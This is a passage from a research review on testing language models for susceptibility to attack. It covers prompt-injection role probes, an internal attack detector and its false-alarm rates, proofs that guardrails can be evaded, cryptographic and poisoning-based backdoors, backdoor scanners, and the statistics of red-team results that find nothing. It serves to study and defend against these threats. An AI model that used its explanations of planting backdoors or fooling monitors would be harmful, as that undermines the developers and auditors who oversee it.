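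Mogford then replaced all the activations for a successful piece of invented reasoning with those for its plain rewrite. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Two other observations are evidence against the causal account. About 95% of the internal difference between the styled and plain versions lay outside the directions that the probe measures, and CoTness stopped predicting success among texts of the same style. Both are weak evidence, however, because they come from one model and 16 harmful requests.

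In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors accepted that the probe's direction measures role confusion downstream rather than causing it, and based the causal claim on the web page experiment. In that experiment, the command was the same every time, and the score was measured before the model responded, so the response could not have affected it. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with the real tags, respond to claims about the speaker, and cause compliance, and the author argued that such a factor would be role perception or a part of it. This is a good argument, but a claim about the speaker could raise Userness and separately make the command more convincing, and no experiment that changes the surrounding text can fully exclude that.

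In July 2026 another team addressed the gap with a different kind of steering. They put the same command into a web page in two versions, one attributing it to the user and one to a tool, and recorded the average difference between the model's activations on the command. When they added this difference to the activations for the tool version, the success rate of attacks on the agent rose from almost nothing to nearly 80% as they increased the strength, even though the text still attributed the command to a tool. Subtracting the difference from the user version reduced the success rate to almost zero. Adding a random set of numbers did not produce the same rise.

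This is the best evidence so far that role confusion causes prompt injections to succeed. It covers one model, gpt-oss-20b, with 50 attempts at each strength. The added numbers could also contain something besides role, since they capture everything that differs inside the model between the two attributions. The team steered only between the tool and user roles, so we still don't know whether role confusion causes attacks to succeed when they use imitated reasoning, where Mogford had difficulty.

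### Looking for traces of any attack

Role probes need a theory of what goes wrong, but another kind of internal test looks for whatever traces attacks leave in the activations. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest trial of this idea. It tested 40 published attack mechanisms on five open models with 3 to 20 billion weights each. The mechanisms fall into eight categories of five, and include jailbreaks, prompt injections, poisoned documents and backdoors.

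Guo and colleagues paired 500 attacked runs with clean runs of the same tasks for each of the 200 combinations of mechanism and model, giving 100,000 matched pairs. They recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Because both runs in a pair had the same task, the difference in activations shows what the attack changed. No single layer revealed attacks on all five models. The pattern of change across the layers was more informative, and let them assign an unseen mechanism to the right category 82.5% of the time. Using only the attack's success and refusal rates was slightly more accurate, at 85%.

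A monitor in real use has no attack-free version of each run for comparison. Guo and colleagues therefore built MechAudit, a detector that compares a single run with a stored sample of harmless runs on the same model. It combines a classifier trained on known attacks with a measure of how far the run is from normal activity, whether or not it resembles a known attack. Either check can raise an alert.

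To imitate the arrival of a new attack, Guo and colleagues trained the detector on all but one of 40 attack mechanisms and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each mechanism. On average, it caught 81.1% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 0.70% of harmless runs. When they left a whole category out of training, it still caught 78.1%. These results bear directly on the main promise of internal testing, which is that a detector can catch attacks it has never seen. That ability depends on calibrating the detector to the model. When they moved it to another model without recalibrating it, and also withheld the attack's category, it caught only 5%.

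A much simpler classifier, which looked only at short sequences in the text and had no access to activations, caught 92.7% of attacks on average. But it caught none from the mechanism it handled worst, while MechAudit caught at least half of the attacks from every mechanism, averaged over the five models. MechAudit's result is arguably better despite its lower average, because attackers can choose a mechanism that a monitor misses. The simpler classifier's higher average also shows that access to activations doesn't automatically make a detector better.

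### Why most alerts would be false

A false alarm rate of 0.70% sounds negligible, but its practical meaning depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is an attack, and that the detector monitors 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 81 |
| Harmless runs | 99,900 | 699 |
| Total | 100,000 | 780 |

Only 81 of the 780 alerts are real, or about 10%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are attacks, TPR the share of attacks detected and FPR the share of harmless runs that raise an alert, then

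share of alerts that are real = TPR × *p* ÷ (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

If 1 run in 100 were an attack, about 54% of the alerts would be real. If only 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, just over a ninth of the measured rate, for half the alerts to be real. The detector's performance also varies between models. On the DeepSeek model it raised false alarms on 1.55% of harmless runs, so only about 5% of alerts would be real if 1 run in 1,000 were an attack. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms than the trial did, because Guo and colleagues calibrated the detector on deliberately difficult harmless material, such as encoded text and discussions of security.

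Alerts that are mostly false can still be useful. In the example, someone who checks only the flagged runs reviews 780 instead of 100,000 and finds 81 of the 100 attacks. Shutting down the service at every alert would be a poor use of the detector. Guo and colleagues recommend using alerts to start logging, containment or a second check of what the model did.

They also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. That is a serious limitation, given what adaptive attacks did to the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can see the activations or the detector's responses may be able to craft an attack that leaves no recognisable trace. Their 81.1% result is for new attacks, so it is little evidence of how MechAudit would perform against attacks designed to defeat it. It also doesn't establish that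 the method works on leading commercial models, which are far larger than the five tested.

### An attack detected is not an attack that worked

An alert from MechAudit means that the run looks like an attack, not that the attack succeeded. MechAudit told attacks from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues also tried to tell successful attacks from failed ones using the same activations and 40,640 runs with known outcomes, but the AUROC was 0.512, hardly better than guessing.

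This seems to conflict with the findings from the role probes, which did predict success. Part of the explanation may be that Ye and colleagues scored the attacker's words for a specific kind of confusion, while Guo and colleagues read the last token of the prompt and looked for one pattern that would mark success across very different attacks.

Pooling data can also make a measure look more predictive than it is. When Guo and colleagues pooled all their runs, the AUROC for predicting success rose to 0.656, but only because the method had learned which combinations of attack and model usually succeed. Pooling styled and plain text could inflate CoTness's predictive power in the same way, which would fit Mogford's finding that this power disappeared once style was fixed. The Userness result is less open to this objection because it held among templates that made the same claim.

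In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal methods on the same prompt injections and grouped the attacks by whether they worked. They used two open models, each with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group of attacks from the harmless inputs.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
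|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | How far the model's attention shifts from the user's task to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
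| Adapted role probe | How much the outside text resembles system text internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at spotting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at spotting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves less trace and influences the answer more. Anyone choosing a monitor for Gemma by overall score would pick PIShield, at 0.935, even though Attention Tracker is better at spotting successful injections.

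There are two reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to a common format, which may have changed what some of them measure. They also used a single recipe to strengthen some failed attacks until they worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could score well there by detecting the recipe's wording. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen used the recipe, and the methods divided in the same way.

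Other work they cite suggests the same. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which an agent based on Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. Qin and colleagues trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would give in. The first detected injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which would succeed, while the second averaged 0.953. So activations can contain information about whether an attack will succeed, at least for prompt injection, but a probe trained to detect attacks won't necessarily pick it up.

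### From watching runs to testing a checkpoint

Even a perfect predictor of which attacks will work would be a monitor, because it scores one run at a time and its output depends on what people send to the model. A susceptibility test has to score the checkpoint. MechAudit could raise no alerts for a month because nobody attacked the model, or raise a thousand for attacks that the model resisted. This limit also applies to the backdoor attacks among the 40 mechanisms, because detecting a run that contains the trigger is a different task from scanning a model's weights for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

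Of the internal methods described here, the role probe comes closest to a susceptibility test, because a tester can run it on ordinary conversations before anyone attacks. The tester would relabel users' messages as tool output and measure how much Userness remains. A model that relied on the tags would score near zero, so the 76 to 88% that Ye and colleagues found reflects how the models themselves identify speakers. A developer could repeat the measurement after a repair to see whether training had changed how the model identifies speakers or had only taught it to recognise more attacks.

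Both gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b had Userness scores in that high range, and imitated reasoning broke both. A tester who used only standard injections might have passed the larger model. The probe had indicated a weakness that those injections missed. But it didn't show that the smaller model would be much easier to break with attacks already in circulation, which a company choosing between the two would want to know.

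Nobody has shown that a model with lower Userness on relabelled text is harder to attack. The predictions so far compare attacks on the same model. Ranking models would require taking the same measurement on many checkpoints and then running new attacks on each. Four open models are too few for that, and outside auditors seldom have the white-box access needed to add the leading closed ones.

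## The case that no test can clear a model

Attack tests and internal probes can both reveal a weakness, but some researchers argue that neither can ever show that a model is free of certain weaknesses. They conclude that anyone who deploys a model should assume it has these weaknesses and plan around them. They accept testing but object to relaxing the plan because a test went well. They have two mathematical arguments, one about prompts and one about backdoors.

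### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out a proof, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. Vassilev considers an organisation that has guardrails to enforce a policy on which prompts its AI system should refuse. The guardrails can include filters on the training data, safety training, and programs that run alongside the model. He treats them all as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

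He begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Such a system can receive infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one.

The next step comes from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print one word a million times, but for most long strings, no program that prints them is much shorter than the string itself. Vassilev takes a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, and considers this statement:

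every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

Suppose *n* is a million and the checker accepts a proof of the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program contains the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, and the instructions for searching and checking, whose length doesn't depend on *n*. If the instructions take 100,000 bits, the whole program takes about 100,020. But it outputs a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof,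 even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. He gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt and so have a finite number of possible prompts. A tester could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of just 100 tokens.

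### From an unprovable statement to a jailbreak

The conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow from the theorem as it stands. The checker cannot prove a fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need that fact to block the prompt. Vassilev even defines the forbidden prompts in his proof as ones that the policy blocks. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail, and the theorem applies to it, but no prompt gets past it.

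Nobody would want a system that refuses everything, however, and Vassilev has a better argument, based on the ambiguity of language. A useful system has to answer some requests without knowing their purpose. His example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, for an academic discussion or for attack instructions. A guardrail that allows the request will sometimes help a thief, but one that blocks it will turn away historians and students. People can create this kind of ambiguity in endless ways, and no finite set of rules is likely to anticipate them all.

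This argument is persuasive, and it fits with UK AISI having found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But it rests on what we know about language and present systems, so it makes Vassilev's conclusion likely without proving it.

### How hard the prompt is to find

Even if some prompt can always defeat a system, that prompt may be very hard to find. Suppose one prompt in 10^30 defeats a system. An attacker who guessed at random a billion times a second would need about 30 trillion years on average to find one. If one prompt in a thousand defeated the system, the same attacker would need a fraction of a second. Real attackers don't guess at random, but the example shows that a developer can learn little about the danger from knowing only that such a prompt exists.

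Vassilev accepts this point, and notes that his proof provides no method of attack. In a statement NIST released in June 2026, he recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one found, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

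His answer therefore depends on attack testing, since a developer can't know whether an attack has become too expensive without estimating its cost, as FAR.AI did for four models. Developers also need to renew the estimate, because guardrails and attackers' methods change. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes similar advice from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password. She wants every model update or prompt change to trigger a series of attack tests automatically.

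### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The argument about backdoors is mathematically stronger, because its theorems concern the weakness itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that will get it approved. It could sell this service to applicants.

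Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one that an honest company would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. Modern encryption depends on similar assumptions.

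One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the finished model. The check treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the model handles them as before. When an input contains a valid signature, the check sets the output instead.

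A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model misbehaves. The construction works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester with black-box access could attack the model for years without learning whether it has the backdoor. White-box access might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but the tester still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor.

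Another construction is undetectable even with white-box access. It applies to a small network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and trains only the output weights. For an input *x*, the network's decision is

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and the *w*ᵢ come from training. The dishonest company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden pattern, and the secret key is the direction of that pattern. Adding the key to an input moves every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so it also reverses the decision.

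Detecting the hidden pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The bank can then inspect every weight and all the training data without finding anything wrong. This secrecy has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

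Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

### How far this is from a language model

The white-box result does not extend to today's language models. They have many layers, and developers train all the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors. A pattern hidden in the random starting weights might not survive this training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave the question open.

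The signature method is closer to language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A bank that received such a network could not remove the backdoor by training it further, but it might well become suspicious when the training had no effect.

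The bank has some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the company didn't choose. This would be expensive, and it helps only if the bank knows how the model should be trained. The bank could also add random noise to each application, so that tiny changes no longer affect the decision. A company that expected the noise could prepare larger changes, and enough noise to stop those might make the model useless.

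Both constructions need a dishonest trainer, which is a realistic worry for someone who downloads weights from a stranger. A developer checking its own model is more likely to worry about an outsider who has planted text in the training data. The outsider can't write a signature check into the weights or choose the random numbers, so the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues don't rule out detecting that kind of backdoor.

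### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This implied that larger models were harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

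They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text for every weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and these taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

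The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated, and with 250 or more documents the rise was above 200 at every model size. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training text, calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents.

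| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Under the old assumption, poisoning the largest model would have taken more than 600 times as many documents as it did. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, which may explain why the number of poisoned documents required stays nearly constant.

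Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well as a clean model on standard tests.

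Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than leading commercial ones. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text would survive the later stages of training that make a model useful and safe.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text and used only clean data afterwards. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur naturally where the agent works, the largest agent carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. A trigger made of rare characters worked much less well, at 10.5% for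 the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and tests of their general abilities showed no sign of a problem.

The largest agent still sometimes obeyed the trigger when the poison made up only 0.0005% of the text. That much poison is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. So the effect of a small amount of poison can survive clean training, at least in small models.

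### Whether a poisoned trigger can stay secret

Planting a backdoor by poisoning the training data is easy, but the backdoor lacks the cryptographic protection of the signature method. Kaneko proves this for backdoors in which the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. Those labels show the model which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour.

The proof is that if training on such examples installs the rule in a model, then training is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn it by running the same training. If no one can learn the rule efficiently from examples, the attacker's training can't install it either.

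Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of sixteen numbers. In the easy version, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors designed to escape detection, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Defenders with enough examples recovered these rules about as accurately as the attackers had installed them.

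The examples are hard to get, because a tester who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor won't have thousands of inputs that set it off. Kaneko tried to get them with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, and with more data it usually worked for up to eight. When the trigger required ten phrases at once, most runs failed. The theorem removes one obstacle to recovering a known backdoor, but a tester still has to find signs of an unknown one.

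### What backdoor scanners find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduces a scanner for open-weight models that looks for such signs. It relies on the tendency of a poisoned model to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner lets the model generate text freely, collects phrases that keep recurring, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The tester needs the weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does.

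According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 88% detection rate is impressive for a method that starts with so little information. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 13.

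The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first stage on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series (Harry Potter in this test). Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The scanner's later stages can't rank a trigger that the model never produces. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence against a fixed phrase planted by poisoning, but little evidence against a topic used as a trigger or a signature check written into the weights.

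*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a newer method that does not need the model to output what it has memorized. The method reads the early layers of a fine-tuned model and scores all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first without being given the phrase, its length or any sign that a backdoor existed. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. Because the method looks for individual tokens, it would probably also work poorly on triggers with no fixed wording.

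Auditors without the weights have fewer options. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, a study from August, propose an audit for language models that sort texts into categories and give a short reason for each decision. When a trigger determines the category, the reason often has little connection with the text. The audit measures this as

drift = 1 − the larger of *G*₁ and *G*₂

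where *G*₁ is the share of the meaningful words in the reason that also appear in the text, and *G*₂ is the reason's closest similarity to any one clause of the text. The auditor needs 256 clean examples to set the threshold for an alarm, but no knowledge of the trigger.

Liu and Zou tested the audit on two models with 7 billion weights, using five sets of texts and four types of backdoor. Before the audit, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With the audit in place, fewer than 2% of attacks got through in most cases, and the audit rejected at most 3.7% of clean texts. In the worst case, 50% of attacks using one type of backdoor still got through on a Qwen model that sorted news articles. On a Mistral model, 1% of attacks using the same type got through.

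The audit did much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give convincing reasons. Liu and Zou added a second stage to check whether the evidence the model quoted supported its decision. Even when they allowed it to reject 10% of clean texts, between 46% and 63% of attacks got through. They recommend using the audit to select texts for human review, not as proof that a model is safe. Like MechAudit, the audit checks individual inputs rather than the whole model.

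## What it shows when no attack succeeds

When no attack in a test succeeds, testers call it a null result, and people interpret it differently depending on which of the three views of testing they hold. Those who favour attack testing tend to take it as evidence that the model is robust. Those who look inside the model object that the result doesn't show why the attacks failed, since a model that has memorised familiar attacks can score as well as one that can tell speakers apart. Those who assume the weakness is there whatever the result reply that the test measured only the limits of the tester's ability. The part of this dispute that concerns arithmetic can be settled.

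### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a tester draws attacks at random from a fixed pool, and a share *p* of the pool would work. One draw fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* failures, the tester wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

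(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The value 3 ÷ *n* is the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence. If *p* were any higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

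FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, so a true success rate of up to 0.3% remains possible. At that rate, another 500 random attacks would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.997^500) of including at least one success. Timm and colleagues put the pool of possible attacks at more than 100 million combinations of techniques, so a 0.3% rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

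The same arithmetic supports a more favourable conclusion when two models face the same attacks. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 18 were universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none were on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were as weak as Gemini, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be less than one in ten million. This is strong evidence that Sol resists this kind of attack better than Gemini does.

FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided attacks also failed against Sol. Adding them to the random attacks to get a bound of 3 ÷ 1,500 would be wrong, because the specialist chose them instead of drawing them at random from the pool. Expert guidance multiplied the share of universal jailbreaks by about 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini. If 0.3% of random attacks worked on Sol, and expertise helped only as much as it did on Grok, the specialist should have found about 18. Finding none suggests that the true rate for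 random attacks is well below 0.3%, unless expertise is much less useful against a well-defended model.

An imperfect judge weakens the bound. If the tester recognises a working attack only with probability *s*, each draw produces a recorded success with probability *p* × *s*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3 ÷ (*s* × *n*). If FAR.AI's scoring missed half of the universal jailbreaks, the 0.3% bound would rise to 0.6%. Its judge did miss nearly a quarter of individual successes, so the scoring may have missed universal jailbreaks near the 75% threshold.

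The bound also means that a null result can show a model is expensive to break only if the tester spent heavily on trying. If each attack costs *c*, the tester spends *c* × *n* in total, and someone repeating the same random search would spend *c* ÷ *p* on average before the first success. Since *p* is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, this average is at least about *c* × *n* ÷ 3, or a third of what the tester spent. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a more elaborate estimate of the same general kind.

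### An attacker who learns from each failure

Everything above concerns attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to decide what to try next, rather than drawing from the pool.

A lock with six number wheels illustrates the difference. It has a million possible codes, so a thief who tries 1,000 random codes will almost certainly fail, and could correctly conclude that no more than about 0.3% of codes open it. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right number, a second thief can set the wheels one at a time and open the lock in at most 60 tries, even though the first thief's conclusion is still correct.

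Timm and colleagues left such attacks out on purpose and plan to add them to later versions of their standard. FAR.AI acknowledges the omission in its press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026).

This is a large omission because attacks of this kind exist for strong systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they excluded.

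### Defences that passed their first tests

Researchers met this problem well before language models became common. From the early 2010s they studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. For example, an attacker could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Many teams published defences, along with tests that the defences passed.

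In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a defence could withstand the standard attacks and still be weak. Those attacks calculated which small changes to an image would push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defences disrupted that calculation without removing the underlying weakness, so an attacker who knew about the disruption could work around it. Tramèr and colleagues examined adaptive attacks on further defences in 2020. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of known and simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences in this period, and the same happened to defences against poisoning and backdoors.

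A null result is even harder to interpret for a language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) points out that older research usually set a precise limit on the attacker, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A tester could then search a well-defined set of inputs. Someone attacking a language model can send any text, so the tester can't say exactly which inputs a failed search has covered.

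Automated search is also a weaker tool for language models than for images. On images, an algorithm that needed little compute found more damaging inputs than any person could, so its failure was informative if the tester had adapted it to the defence. On language models, skilled people still outperform the algorithms. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search on a selection of defences. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Testing with automated search alone would therefore have missed many weaknesses that people could find.

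Their twelve defences, published in October 2025 with the results of adaptive attacks, fall into four groups:

| Approach | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or repeating instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% on all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% on one, and every case tested on the other two |
| Filtering with a separate detector | 4 | Above 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
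| Hiding a check that the attacker does not know about | 2 | Every case tested on one; 76% on the other, or 95% with knowledge of its design |

The trained model that adaptive attacks broke 96% of the time had a reported attack success rate of only 2% on a standard benchmark.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a good one can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is logically correct, but some null results are stronger evidence than others. Cryptographers also have no proof that most ciphers are secure, yet they trust a cipher more after many able people who know exactly how it works have tried for years to break it. Nasr and colleagues themselves describe robustness in security as the failure of the strongest attackers. A null result can therefore be considerable evidence of robustness if the people who failed were strong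 enough attackers.

### Why the strength of the test matters

The point can be made exact. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the system has a weakness that a capable attacker could exploit, and let *d* be the probability that the test would find such a weakness if it existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weakness is there after a null result is

π × (1 − *d*) ÷ (π × (1 − *d*) + 1 − π)

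UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its 2025 report, so one might set π, the probability before testing that the weakness exists, at an illustrative 90%. If a test that would find an existing weakness 95% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 31%. It falls only to 82% if the test would find the weakness half the time, and to 89% if it would find it a tenth of the time.

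I think this resolves much of the disagreement between the first and third views. A sceptic who says a null result reflects the tester's limits is claiming that *d* is small, while someone who calls it evidence of robustness is claiming that *d* is large. To settle the matter, they need to know how the same tester does against systems with known weaknesses, which the null result alone can't tell them.

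FAR.AI provides part of that check. The same attacks found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, so their failure on GPT-5.6 Sol was not due to broken tools. But attacks that find weaknesses in poorly defended models may still miss those in a well-defended one. Finding out would require a stronger tester to examine the same model, which is close to what happened with GPT-5.6.

### Two results on GPT-5.6 Sol

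Press reports in July 2026 said that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on which FAR.AI found none. UK AISI's list of posts includes nothing on this model's safeguards, so the fullest account is from the model's developer, OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, confirms the finding and is fairly candid about it.

UK AISI tested in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to block. It found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often developing them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, which matters because a jailbreak that confuses the model is of little use to an attacker. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks,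 but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The two sets of tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Week of 13 July 2026 | Several rounds before launch |
| Access | The model's interface, without inside information | The exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live labels from the classifiers |
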